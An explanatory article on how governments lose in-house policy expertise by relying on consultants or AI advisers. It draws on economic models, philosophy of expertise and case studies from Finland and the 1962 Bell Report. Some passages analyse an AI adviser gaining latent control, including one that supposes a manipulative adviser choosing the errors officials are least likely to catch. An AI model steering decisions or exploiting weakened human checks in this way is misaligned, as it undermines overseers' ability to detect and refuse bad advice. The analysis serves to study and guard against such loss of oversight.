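# Erosion of government in-house expertise through dependence on AI advice

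## The worry and the terms needed to state it

The worry is that a government that relies on artificial intelligence (AI) for policy analysis will gradually lose the ability to do that analysis or to judge it. In-house expertise means the knowledge and analytic skill of a government's own permanent staff, as opposed to what the government can hire or buy. Governments have bought analysis from management consultancies and contractors for decades, and critics say this left some departments unable to do the work themselves or to tell good work from bad. The hypothesis about AI extends that criticism. In both cases, the concern is that ministers and officials keep the right to decide but lose the means to evaluate or reject what an adviser tells them.

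Suppose a health minister must decide how the state pays its hospitals, and receives a recommendation to replace fixed annual budgets with a payment for each treatment, which should cut waiting times by a tenth. The department once employed a small group of economists who would have rebuilt that estimate from hospital records and asked which hospitals would record patients as sicker than they are in order to collect more. They might have found that the whole gain depended on nurses whom nobody could recruit. But over fifteen years the department bought more and more of this work from outside, and the economists left or moved into managing the purchases. The minister can still reject the recommendation, but the department no longer has anyone who could find grounds for doing so.

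The recommendation could come from a consultancy or from a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes Redbox, a UK government tool built on such models. It notes that a minister new to a subject can question a model as well as ask an official for advice. The Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, a post by the head of a Cabinet Office foresight team, mentions a news story about a UK minister who used AI for policy advice. Neither source describes a department that has lost the ability to check the advice it receives.

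### The argument in four links

The worry is a chain of causal claims, and it breaks if any one of them is false.

1. A government that obtains analysis from outside does less analysis of its own.
2. Staff who do less analysis lose the skill of doing it.
3. Staff who have lost the skill can no longer judge the analysis they receive.
4. A government that cannot judge advice cannot refuse it, so the adviser comes to hold effective authority, meaning actual influence over what the government decides, whoever holds the legal right.

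Nominal authority is the legal right to make the decision. The minister keeps it throughout, so the process is hard to see from an organisation chart.

None of the four links is about AI, so applying the argument to AI requires a fifth claim, that AI systems resemble consultants in the relevant respects because they take over the same tasks and supply work that is hard to check without the skill to do it. The history of consultants is evidence about AI only to the extent that this resemblance holds.

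Several recent works state the worry about AI directly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes politicians who ostensibly make the decisions but rely on AI systems for advice on what legislation to pass, how to write it and even what the existing law is. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) adds that governments which automate administrative work may erode their own expertise and find it increasingly hard to reverse course. Social Europe's *AI's real danger is what it does well* argues that junior posts, where people practise judgement and pass it on, go first because AI most easily matches their output. The institution gets no warning of the loss because it measures its output, which AI keeps up. These works argue about what could happen, and none measures the skill of a government's staff before and after it adopted AI.

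Using outside advice does not always mean doing less analysis in-house. *Policy Consultancy in Comparative Perspective*, the introduction to a study of six countries, separates two patterns. Consultants may replace permanent staff as the bureaucracy shrinks, or governments may hire them in fields where priorities are shifting and the permanent staff is growing too. In the second case, a department can buy a great deal of analysis and still do as much of its own as before. The same is true when officials use an AI model to draft documents. An official might spend the hours saved visiting hospitals, as the Institute for Government hopes, and end up knowing more.

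### What policy analysts do

A policy analyst works out what a government could do about a problem and what would probably follow from each option. In a ministry, this means gathering evidence, comparing options, weighing conflicting claims, and drafting the paper that recommends a course to the minister. Senior officials and ministers then ask why the analyst reached that conclusion, partly to check the quality of the work and partly, as the Institute for Government notes, to bring out the trade-offs in a recommended approach. The Northcote-Trevelyan Report of 1854, in effect the founding document of the British civil service, already gave permanent officials the task of advising ministers and to some extent influencing them.

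Much of what a good analyst contributes is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and which no document records. In the Institute for Government's example of hospital efficiency, published research helps, but the analyst also needs to know which parts of the system people are gaming and how doctors, nurses and administrators will react to a change. A department that archives its old reports can still lose this knowledge when its analysts leave.

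Policy capacity is a government's ability to gather evidence, analyse options and carry out what it decides. Wu, Ramesh and Howlett (2015), in *Policy capacity*, divide it into analytical, operational and political parts, and look for each in individuals, in organisations and in the wider system of government. The analytical part is the ability to work out which measures would achieve a goal. The operational part is the ability to organise the money, staff and agencies needed to carry out a measure, and the political part is the ability to win and keep support for it. A government can be strong in some parts and weak in others. The health department in the example might pay every hospital on time, and the minister might easily win parliament's support, while nobody in government could tell whether the payment formula shortens waits.

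The erosion argument is mainly about a government's analytical capability. "Hollowing out" is a wider term, used when a government's own capability shrinks because outsiders take over its work, whether that work is giving advice, running services or building computer systems.

Government departments had gaps in their knowledge in the past, too. *Policy Consultancy in Comparative Perspective* reports work by the political scientist Edward Page, who distinguished four kinds of expertise: scientific, policy field, process (how to get a measure through government) and instruments such as regulations. Page found that officials were mostly experts in process and noticeably short of the other three. If these shortages existed before a government turned to outside advisers, some of what looks like erosion is a gap that already existed, so testing the argument requires a record of what staff could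 do beforehand.

### Losing a skill, and losing the power to judge

A department can lose a skill in two ways, which call for different remedies. Deskilling is the loss, through lack of practice, of a skill that a person or organisation once had. For example, a health economist who has managed contracts for ten years may no longer be able to build an estimate. Missed learning is the failure of newcomers to acquire a skill because a tool or supplier does the tasks that used to teach it. A graduate who joined last year may never learn to build an estimate for this reason. Regular practice might restore the economist's skill, but the graduate needs a teacher, and after enough retirements the department may not have one. A study that tests experienced staff before and after they adopt a tool would not detect missed learning.

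The Institute for Government sees a real danger that officials doing policy work will miss out on learning. Language models are good at collecting evidence and turning it into proposals, the tasks through which officials have traditionally first built their expertise. Adopting these models could therefore make expertise in a field both more valuable and harder to acquire. The think tank suggests reserving some basic tasks for junior staff, or moving to something closer to apprenticeship.

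The step from lost skill to lost judgement is the most open to doubt, because producing an analysis and evaluating one are different activities. An official who could not build the hospital estimate might still ask for its assumptions, compare it with what happened in another country, and check the forecast against waiting times two years later. Such an official would be what procurement specialists call an intelligent customer, a buyer that knows enough to specify, question and reject what a supplier provides. This takes less expertise than doing all the work oneself, but how much less is unclear, since some errors are visible only to people who have handled the material. The missing nurses are an error of that sort, and the Institute for Government warns that a language model's mistakes often sound plausible and take knowledge of the field to detect. But the Institute says in the same paper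 that checking a model's work is much like checking another official's, which departments do every day.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, can lead to the same bad decision even when people's skills are intact. Excellent economists may approve the hospital recommendation with little checking because it is late on a Friday and the document looks finished. More training in economics would not help them, but it might help a department that has forgotten how the estimate works.

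### Advice, approval and refusal

An AI system that recommends a hospital funding formula gives advice, which somebody else has to approve, whereas one that sends the money on its own executes policy. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that also applies to ministries, treats proposing, recommending, approving and executing as powers that an organisation can assign separately. The erosion argument is about advice. This matters because the usual safeguard against a faulty AI system is to have a person approve what it recommends, and according to the argument, that safeguard can decay.

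Under the same framework, approval is meaningful only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists similar requirements for reviewers: adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. The four links concern competence. A minister with excellent staff but only twenty minutes to decide also lacks control, and more in-house expertise would not fix that without more time.

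The worry is that government will lose control of the work it delegates, not that it delegates at all. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares delegation with representative democracy, where citizens hand lawmaking to others and remain in charge as long as they can still understand, criticise and replace them. By this test, a health department can hand its modelling to an outsider and stay in control if it could notice poor work and find someone else to do it. It fails the test if it can't recognise poor work, or if it can but has no other way to get the analysis done.

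Latent advisor control is an adviser's ability to determine decisions because the decider cannot detect or refuse bad advice, whether or not the adviser uses that ability. Economists have formal models of the gap between the right to decide and real control, and *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends them to AI systems that draw up the menu of options. Niu argues in *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) that approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the record behind it. This may be the everyday cause of dependence, which can therefore be a rational choice for everyone involved.

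An honest and accurate adviser might hold this power for years and do no visible harm. A defender of AI advice can fairly say that a department is better governed when it follows good recommendations it could not have written than when it follows its own bad ones. But even an accurate recommendation can favour some interests over others. Paying per treatment, for example, may favour large city hospitals over small rural ones, and a draft can build in that preference without stating it. The Institute for Government makes this point about language models, whose first drafts may place some political principles above others in ways the minister would reject. The minister can reject such a preference only if someone is able to find it.

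### Where the idea comes from

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, described the political "master" as a dilettante facing the expert. He meant every kind of master, from an absolute monarch to an elected parliament or the voters. The text is part of *Economy and Society*, which his wife Marianne published in 1921/22, after his death (Sager and Rosser, *Weberian Bureaucracy*, 2021). One of Weber's examples is Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose angry decrees on the abolition of serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. Weber added that officials protect their advantage through secrecy, prefer a poorly informed parliament, and resist its attempts to get expert knowledge of its own.

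The experts in this account are the government's permanent staff. A minister can therefore be in the same position with in-house experts as with outside ones, and rebuilding a department's analytic staff would not automatically return control to elected politicians. The useful question is who holds the expertise and whom they answer to. *Consultocracy and its discontents* (Ylönen and Kuusela, 2018), a study of Finnish ministries, describes the traditional chain of accountability, in which civil servants answer to the government, the government to parliament, and parliament to the people. A consultant is outside that chain and mainly has a reputation to lose.

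Weber also gave reasons to doubt that dependence always ends in control. He argued that being indispensable does not make a group powerful, or slaves would have ruled the economies that could not run without them. Rulers had also learned to protect themselves by gathering experts into councils and using one to check another. A constitutional king could control officials better than an absolute one because public criticism gave him another source of information. A dilettante with several rival experts, or a free press, is therefore in a stronger position than one with a single adviser. Weber also thought that in one field, business, private firms knew more than officials because the firms' mistakes cost them money.

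Outside advisers became the main concern once governments began to adopt business methods in the 1980s, a movement that scholars call New Public Management. In 1991, Christopher Hood and Michael Jackson coined the word "consultocracy" for rule in which hired experts do work, and hold influence, that belonged to officials and politicians. Saint-Martin (1998), in *The New Managerialism and the Policy Influence of Consultants in Government*, objected that people who used the word assumed that demand for business expertise had made consultants powerful. Saint-Martin compared Britain, Canada and France to examine how consultants had gained power or failed to gain it. *Policy Consultancy in Comparative Perspective* discusses the term alongside a more neutral one, the "contracting state", which covers governments that buy many goods and services from private firms and leaves open who ends up in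 charge.

Jonathan Boston's 1994 warning is closer to the four links. He was writing about New Zealand, where reformers had reorganised the public service around contracts. *The State under Contract*, a New Zealand Books review of a book Boston edited, lists competitive tendering and contracting out among the features of the new model. Boston asked what would follow if departments bought policy advice in the same way. They risked "losing their specialist, in-house advisory capacity" (quoted in Ylönen and Kuusela) and becoming contract managers who process what contractors supply. An adviser with little competition and better information than the buyer could then deliver work below the agreed standard, select or distort the facts, or overcharge. It could also recommend policies that increase demand for its own services, such as, in the hospital example, a payment formula so intricate that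 the department has to hire the adviser to run it.

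## Formal and philosophical accounts of how advice becomes control

The department in Boston's warning keeps the right to say no but loses influence because its supplier knows more than it does. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this situation. Its terms "formal" and "real" authority mean the same as nominal and effective authority.

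### Why good advice leaves the decider less informed

The model has a principal (the minister in the hospital example), who holds the right to decide, and an agent (the adviser), who investigates and proposes. They face several projects that look identical until somebody studies them. At least one would be a disaster, so a person who knows nothing about them does not pick at random. The minister's favourite project is worth B to the minister. If the adviser's favourite goes ahead instead, the minister gets αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests coincide.

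Each side chooses how hard to study. The minister learns everything about the projects with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The adviser does the same with probability e. Raising either probability takes effort. There are three possible results:

- With probability E the minister is informed and picks the minister's own favourite, whatever the adviser proposes.
- With probability (1−E)e only the adviser is informed, and the minister approves the proposal.
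- With probability (1−E)(1−e) neither is informed and nothing happens.

The adviser therefore has effective authority with probability (1−E)e. In that case, it is rational for the minister to approve the adviser's proposal, because refusing yields nothing and choosing blindly risks picking the disastrous option.

The minister's expected payoff is EB + (1−E)eαB − g(E), where g(E) is the cost of becoming informed. The minister studies up to the point where a little more information is worth exactly what it costs:

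(1−αe)B = g′(E)

The left side is the value of being informed. An informed minister gets B, while an uninformed one gets αeB on average by relying on the adviser. When the adviser knows more (higher e) or shares more of the minister's aims (higher α), this gap narrows and the minister studies less.

The effect can be large, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Let B be 1 and let the cost of study be E²/2, so that E = 1−αe. With a mediocre adviser (α = 0.5, e = 0.4), the minister is informed 80% of the time and the adviser has effective authority in 8% of cases. With an excellent one (α = 0.9, e = 0.9), the minister is informed 19% of the time and the adviser has effective authority in 73% of cases. Although the minister has handed over most of the control, the minister's payoff after the cost of study rises from 0.52 to 0.83.

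Aghion and Tirole also find a reason for principals to stay partly ignorant on purpose: agents work less when they expect a well-informed principal to overrule them. That may hold for a consultant or an ambitious official, but a language model has no career to protect and does not obviously try less hard when its users overrule it. The minister's drop in effort does not depend on the adviser reacting this way. In extensions of the model, principals investigate less and approve more when they supervise many agents or face a short deadline.

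The model explains inattention better than erosion, because the minister chooses E afresh for each decision and no skill decays in between. If the adviser turned bad, the minister could study harder next time. The minister also has some protection in the model, since blind approval makes sense only while the average proposal beats doing nothing, and a minister who expected to lose from following advice would stop.

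### Why one recommendation does not teach the rest

Whether a minister can learn the adviser's trade from the advice itself depends on the subject. Suppose each step up in the government's payment per treatment shortens the hospital wait by exactly one week, and only the adviser knows how many steps would clear the wait entirely. Suppose the minister also knows that the adviser would like to leave a two-week wait, perhaps because private clinics profit from queues. A single recommendation is then enough for the minister to learn everything the adviser knew. If the adviser recommends five steps, the minister can work out that seven would clear the wait, and order seven.

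Callander (2008), in *A Theory of Policy Expertise*, argues that formal models had usually treated expertise as a single piece of information that a layperson can recover from a single recommendation. Real policy areas are often messier. Hospitals might hire more surgeons at one payment rate and start turning away complicated patients at the next, so knowing the waiting time at one rate reveals little about the waiting time at another. Callander concludes that a legislature can delegate only issues that are sufficiently complex. On a simple issue, the legislature would be tempted to adjust the expert's recommendation to suit its own preference, and an expert who foresaw this would have little reason to be candid.

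The complexity that makes delegation possible also gives the expert power. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) model the link between policies and outcomes as a randomly wandering line that the expert can see and the decider cannot. The decider knows how the line tends to move, where it starts and what the expert wants. Even so, they identify an equilibrium in which the decider appears to rubber-stamp the recommendation but has thought it through before accepting it. The outcome is exactly the one the expert would have chosen with full legal authority.

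A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the adviser's recommendation leaves a wait of b weeks, and the minister considers going d steps further. Each step would cut the wait by m weeks on average but add s² to its variance. If the minister's dissatisfaction rises with the square of the gap between the outcome and the target, going further is worthwhile only when 2bm is larger than s². With b = 2 and m = 1, the minister stays with the biased recommendation whenever s² is 4 or more. The minister accepts the two-week wait without any deception by the adviser, because the alternatives are too risky to try without knowing their effects. The result assumes that the adviser's preferred outcome is still better for the minister than leaving things as they are.

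Asking an adviser for information about the alternatives can work against a minister. In *The Power of Referential Advice*, Matouschek, Callander and Lambert (2021) model an expert who chooses which facts to give about the other options. This expert does better than one who only recommends, because well-chosen facts put the decider off those options. So a department that requires every submission to list the rejected options gains less protection than it seems to if the adviser writes the list. Detailed preparation can have a similar effect. Hirsch and Shotts, in *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power*, study expertise that helps to carry out one option and cannot be transferred to another. If a consultancy has worked out a complete price list for payment per treatment but nothing for fixed budgets, the minister has to choose between a finished plan and an undeveloped one.

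All these models take the decider's ignorance as given. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, offer a reason why it might persist. Writing about firms and innovation, they define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it, and suggest that this depends largely on related knowledge the firm already has. If ministries are similar, a department needs to know something about hospital staffing before it can find it odd that a report on hospital payments never mentions nurses. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the effort needed to become informed this year would depend on how much the department learned in earlier years. A minister who tried to study harder after a long period of easy approvals would then find it more difficult than before.

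### Fewer mistakes and weaker checks

Results can improve even as an advisor's latent control grows. The figures below are hypothetical. They assume that officials replace every flawed recommendation they catch with a sound decision and never reject good advice.

| Situation | Flawed recommendations per 100 | Share officials catch | Wrong decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers, practised officials | 10 | 80% | 2 |
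| AI adviser, out-of-practice officials | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Adviser wrong half the time, practised officials | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Adviser wrong half the time, out-of-practice officials | 50 | 20% | 40 |

Under normal conditions, the department that switched to AI is doing better, with 1.6 wrong decisions per hundred instead of 2. Its officials have become much worse at catching errors, but better advice has more than made up for this. However, if the flaw rate in the advice rose from 2% to above 2.5%, the department would be worse off than before the switch. If the adviser became wrong half the time, whether through a fault, a bad update or deliberate manipulation, the current officials would let through four times as many bad decisions as the old officials would have.

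An adviser that rarely distorts its recommendations may be more worrying than the dramatic case in the last row of the table. Officials who catch only a fifth of errors would normally find 0.4 flawed papers per hundred. If half the papers were flawed, they would find 10, and even a weak department would notice that. If the adviser distorted just one additional recommendation in a hundred, they would find 0.6. Nobody would notice that increase, and the distorted paper might be the one that mattered. A manipulative adviser could also pick the errors that officials were least likely to spot, so a catch rate measured on honest mistakes would overstate how well officials' checks protect against manipulation.

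How quickly might officials get from the first row to the second? Let K stand for a department's skill, starting at 1, and let p stand for how much analysis its staff still do, where 1 means as much as before. Each year the department keeps 90% of its old skill and adds a tenth of its current practice:

K′ = 0.9K + 0.1p

If practice falls from 1 to 0.2, K is about 0.67 after five years and 0.48 after ten, and eventually settles at 0.2. If the catch rate falls in proportion, officials who once caught 80% of errors catch 54% after five years, 38% after ten, and 20% only after about 26. With the AI adviser's 2% flaw rate, wrong decisions drop from 2 per hundred to 0.4 at the start, then rise slowly. They stay below 2 throughout those years, so a minister who compared results with those from before the adviser was introduced would see no reason to worry.

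Recovery is also slow. If the department went back to full practice after ten years, it would need about 16 more years to return to 0.9. These figures depend on the assumed 10% rate. At 5%, skill after ten years would be 0.68, and at 20% it would be 0.29. The equation also leaves out retirements and any skill officials gain by checking the AI's work.

### Published models of knowledge loss

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a fuller account of why people would stop practising. In its model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everybody shares, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, needs to understand the disease and examine the patient. People produce both kinds of knowledge when they work on their own cases, but each person adds so little to the general knowledge that nobody considers it when deciding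 how hard to work.

An AI system then arrives that gives accurate advice about particular cases. People reasonably make less effort, and their decisions improve at first. But the shared stock of knowledge was a by-product of the effort they have stopped making. If X is that stock, next year's stock X′ follows

1/X′ = 1/(X + L) + S

where L is what this year's effort adds and S reflects how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. Better AI lowers L, so X settles at a lower level.

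Whether knowledge falls to zero depends on how strongly effort responds to its rewards. If a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by less than 4%, knowledge declines to a lower but stable level. If effort responds more strongly, AI above a certain accuracy causes knowledge to collapse completely. In both cases, long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less responsive and so protect against collapse. The 4% threshold follows from the mathematical forms they chose, and it is unknown whether a ministry's analysts are above or below it.

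The AI adviser in the model is honest and accurate, so the harm does not depend on AI making mistakes. But the model applies imperfectly to a ministry. The harm arises because individuals ignore how their learning benefits others, whereas a ministry employs its analysts and can pay them to learn. The basic model also assumes that AI supplies knowledge of the particular case and people supply general knowledge. In a health department using a language model, these roles may be nearly reversed, because the system can supply the published research while officials know which hospitals are gaming the figures. In the model, more general knowledge makes human effort more rewarding, because it helps people make sense of their own case. An AI that mainly supplied general knowledge could therefore encourage officials to learn more about their hospitals.

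In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins raises another objection, that the model's successive generations are identical and do not overlap, and argues that including older people would change its main results about stability. Ministries do have overlapping generations, and senior analysts pass on a good deal to junior ones, but this helps only while the department keeps hiring juniors and giving them work. A 2025 model by Ide, which Acemoglu and colleagues summarise, addresses that problem directly. In this model, firms that automate entry-level tasks interrupt the passing of tacit knowledge from experts to novices, which can reduce long-term growth. Although the model is of firms, it comes closer to the concern that government staff will miss chances to learn.

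*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a scenario in which institutions hand decisions to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Human capacity to contest the AI's recommendations falls by up to 8% a year through delegation and by another 9% when that capacity goes unused. In the baseline case, it can no longer be recovered after 15 to 20 years.

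The sources for those rates do not support them. Sahoo cites an article called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory" for a loss of 10–20% a month in complex cognitive skills, and a paper on superintelligence and "the end of humanity" for losses when organisations change personnel. Sahoo credits a 1989 book with tracking the effects of privatisation on the UK Prison Service, but Britain's first privately run prison of modern times opened in 1992. Sahoo also uses such monthly figures to justify an annual rate of about 9%, although a loss of 10–20% a month compounds to 72–93% a year. A supporting case study of the US budget puts 2007 spending on prevention at both $150 billion and 86% of all federal spending, but federal spending that year was about $2.7 trillion.

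Sahoo's model would reach the same conclusion even with better numbers, because its equation only lets capacity fall. The equation multiplies capacity each year by 1 minus the losses, and has no term for practice, training or recruitment that could raise it again. It is therefore unsurprising that a point of no return appears under all three sets of rates Sahoo tries. The paper is best read as a statement of the worry. Studies that measure skill loss directly would be a sounder basis for a forecast.

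### Everyone relies on experts they cannot check

The main objection to the whole argument is that people normally depend on experts they cannot check, so if such dependence meant losing control, nobody would ever have had control. Patients cannot check their surgeons, and passengers cannot check the engineers who certified the plane. Ministers have rarely been able to rebuild an economic model, and few people think they should.

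Part of the reply is that other people can usually check the work. Other surgeons can evaluate an operation that the patient cannot, and so can a court with expert witnesses. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* argues that the ability to understand and challenge delegated work should be spread among the people affected, the professionals in between and the wider public. The hospital economists were a small part of that arrangement. Losing them would matter less in a country with good health economists at its universities and some at its audit office. It would matter more if everyone came to depend on the same AI systems.

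People who lack expertise may still be able to choose sensibly among those who have it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson should decide which of two or more rival experts to believe. He looks for evidence that a novice can use without becoming an expert, including past performance, the arguments that rivals make against each other, agreement among experts, and signs of bias. A ministry can try using all of these, with mixed results.

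Track records are the most promising, since comparing the hospital forecast with later waiting times takes no modelling skill. But waits may fall for other reasons, and by then the consultancy may have sent a new team, or the developer may have replaced the AI model. A record is also most informative about common decisions. Being right about a hundred routine payments is weak evidence that an adviser will be right about the one large reform. Somebody in-house also has to keep the record, and a shrinking department might well drop that modest task.

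A ministry can commission two advisers and have them attack each other's work, much as the rulers Weber described used one expert to check another. This can reveal a missing assumption that officials would not have found alone. But when the argument becomes technical, the minister has to judge by which adviser seems to answer objections better, and a quick, confident reply is weak evidence because a language model can produce one to almost any objection.

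Agreement among advisers adds evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently. If a minister has no prior view on a yes-or-no question and each adviser is right 80% of the time, two advisers who agree independently have a 94% chance of being right. If the second copied the first, the chance is still 80%. Three consultancies that all ask the same AI model could be closer to the second case than the minister realises. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. For example, a second adviser who is good at choosing whom to copy adds some evidence. A ministry would still need to know how each adviser reached its answer.

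Officials can check a firm's interests more easily than an AI model's. They can ask the firm who else pays it and whether it will bid for the contract that its advice would create. An AI model has no shareholdings to declare, but its developer has commercial interests, and training may have unintentionally biased the model towards some policies. Officials would therefore have to look for bias in the recommendations themselves. Checking for conflicts of interest also doesn't protect officials from an adviser's honest mistakes.

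Some philosophers doubt that such tests help novices much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that laypeople cannot settle an expert dispute by studying the subject themselves, but doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably move them from uncertainty to a better justified view. A more basic difficulty for a ministry is that Goldman asks whom to trust, while an official must judge whether a particular recommendation is sound. Good tests of advisers would reduce the number of flawed papers that reach officials, but would do much less to raise the share of those papers that officials catch.

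The objection succeeds against the strongest form of the worry. A government can depend on expertise it does not have and still keep a good deal of control, provided it has independent sources, keeps records of their predictions and can change advisers. These safeguards cost less than a full analytic staff, but they are easy to neglect when the advice has been good for years.

### What a government that never says no might be doing

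Officials may reject advice less often because they are losing control or because the advice is getting better. Sahoo treats a falling rate of challenges as a sign that human capacity is eroding, but the rate alone doesn't show which is happening.

Two departments can have the same record of approvals and rejections but differ in how well they catch bad advice. In the weakened department in the table, 2% of recommendations are flawed and officials catch a fifth of those, so it rejects 0.4 recommendations per hundred. A department with an even better adviser, flawed only 0.5% of the time, and officials who still catch 80% of the flawed recommendations also rejects 0.4 per hundred. The first department makes 1.6 wrong decisions per hundred and would be nearly helpless against a bad adviser, while the second makes 0.1 and would cope fairly well.

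A government that never rejects advice may be right to trust it or may be unable to refuse it. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the data fit both explanations equally well. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their agents, but warn that agents censor themselves. An adviser who knows that the minister hates payment per treatment will not propose it, so the minister will have nothing to reject despite being firmly in charge. A superior may also let small matters pass on purpose, to encourage initiative, and step in only on important ones. Aghion and Tirole therefore propose also looking at who benefits from the decisions and whom people in the organisation try to court. If lobbyists stopped visiting the minister's officials and started visiting the consultancy, that would suggest authority had moved there, though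 the lobbyists might just be going where the competence is.

An evaluator could distinguish the two departments only by seeing how officials handle advice known to be wrong, for instance by planting errors in it, or by asking officials to produce an analysis without an adviser.

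## Case histories and official inquiries into outsourced expertise

Researchers and official inquiries have used accounts, contracts and testimony to reconstruct how particular public bodies came to depend on suppliers. They work from these records because outsiders can rarely plant errors in a ministry's advice to see whether officials catch them. Each case can show which of the four links held in one place, and what else was happening there at the time.

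### Consultants in the Finnish finance ministry

Ylönen and Kuusela asked every Finnish ministry for a record of each payment it made for expert services between 1998 and 2011, including the date, amount, supplier and a brief description of the purpose. They searched these records for patterns and requested the contracts for the cases they selected. They also interviewed 52 people, including 19 civil servants, 14 politicians or party employees and 13 consultants.

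The ministries' yearly spending on such services grew from less than €0.4 billion in 1998 to more than €0.7 billion in 2009. The government was cutting staff in the same years. Between 2006 and 2010 its payroll fell by €216 million while its purchases of outsourced services rose by more than €500 million, and consultants took over much of the expert work. This fits the first link, that a government that buys analysis does less of its own. The longer-run drop from 195,800 government employees in 1990 to 72,984 in 2016 overstates the cuts, because almost 30,000 of those who left the payroll worked for universities that had only changed their legal status, and others worked for agencies that became publicly owned companies.

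One case concerns a firm that advised the finance ministry on pay. The ministry's yearly purchases from it rose from €750 to €219,174 between 2004 and 2010. The ministry also advertised the firm's services on its own website. In one year it paid the firm €140,000 without inviting competing bids, by splitting one project into several contracts, each under the €30,000 limit. Finnish law forbids such splitting, but Ylönen and Kuusela found it in every ministry whose payments they examined. One interviewee said that a €29,900 contract avoided a tender, which could take two months of work.

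The starting sum is so small that the growth rate means little. Officials kept returning to the same supplier because it was easy. This was a kind of dependence, and it gave the firm years of experience that its rivals and the ministry's own staff did not get. But nothing suggests that the ministry's staff had once known how to design a pay system and then lost that skill.

In a separate case in the same ministry, a self-employed consultant worked for several years under contracts that lacked even basic details of his work. He told the researchers that he sometimes "knew the ministry better than its section managers". A director at the ministry agreed. The director's predecessor had left long before the director arrived, and by then the consultant understood the organisation, including the director's own duties, better than anyone else.

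The dependence ended once the new director had learned the job. After that, the director said, the consultant "no longer had any expertise that I myself did not have". The ministry had lost a person but not a specialist skill, because the consultant mostly knew how the ministry worked, and a capable newcomer can learn that by working there. A department that has to replace its health economists would find it harder to recover. The consultant also helped by introducing the new director to the ministry, which a firm worried about its next contract might have been less willing to do.

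Both sides gave the same account, which makes it credible. But neither described a decision that the ministry got wrong because of him or would have made differently without him. The case therefore supports the claim that an outsider can come to know more than the people in charge, but it is unknown whether he ever used that position to steer them.

From this material Ylönen and Kuusela derive four effects of relying on consultants:

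- Knowledge that the public could have owned becomes a firm's private property, and ministries come to depend on the firm.
- Tacit knowledge erodes inside the ministries.
- Accountability weakens. Officials can blame the consultant for a bad result, and they routinely classify outsourcing papers as commercial secrets, although Finnish government documents are public by default.
- "Instrumental rationality" grows stronger, meaning attention to efficient means at the expense of argument about ends.

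As an example of the last effect, one consultant said that whatever could be converted into euros should be, so that politicians could make their value-based decisions. Ylönen and Kuusela reply that politicians who receive only the euro figures may lack the knowledge to weigh anything else. The effects on accountability and on debate about policy goals do not depend on anyone losing expertise, so they could occur even in a ministry with many excellent economists.

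The researchers acknowledge that they were looking for problems. They chose some cases because the payments looked odd, gave extra weight to whatever interviewees found troubling, and set aside the favourable views that many interviewees, especially the consultants, also held. They aimed to build a theory, not to describe the typical ministry. The study therefore shows that such dependence can arise and can end, but not how often ministries hire consultants without becoming weaker.

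### The American warning of 1962

Concern about outsourced expertise long predates the rise of management consultancies in government. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked the director of the Bureau of the Budget, David Bell, to review the US government's contracts for scientific research. The resulting *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report, drew on questionnaires to agencies, laboratories, universities and contractors, and on interviews at 28 sites. Federal spending on research and development had grown from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to more than $10 billion, and outside institutions did over 80% of the work.

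The Bell Report warned of "a serious trend toward eroding the competence" of the government's own research establishments. It still recommended that the government rely heavily on contractors, provided that full-time officials stayed in control. In an early description of an intelligent customer, it said this meant employing scientists and engineers who could weigh specialists' advice, decide what work to commission and at what cost, and evaluate the results.

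According to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), a blog post on the hearings that followed, Bell also told Congress that officials could not work out in advance which skills to keep and which to buy. They would find out only by developing things, so contracted and in-house work had to overlap. If Bell was right, a government cannot be an intelligent customer if it employs only people who manage contracts.

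The report's figures also count against a simple version of the first link. If outsiders did 80% of $10 billion worth of research, the government still did about $2 billion itself, some twenty times everything it had spent on research before the war. Even after inflation, its own laboratories were doing far more than before. Their competence could still erode because contractors were hiring away scarce scientists by paying them better, not because those scientists had lost their skills through lack of practice.

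The Bureau of the Budget's recommendations fit that diagnosis. It rejected artificial limits on contractors and proposed challenging work for government laboratories, fewer layers of supervision and higher salaries. In *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Kennedy (1962) singled out pay as the matter on which Congress had to act.

The signatories had an interest in the outcome. They included the heads of the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the space agency NASA, the government's three largest research agencies. These officials were unlikely to recommend ending their own agencies' contracts or to say that their staff earned enough. A subcommittee of the Defense Science Board (1962), which advises the Pentagon, examined the same problem and mostly agreed, though it was hardly more independent of the contracting system.

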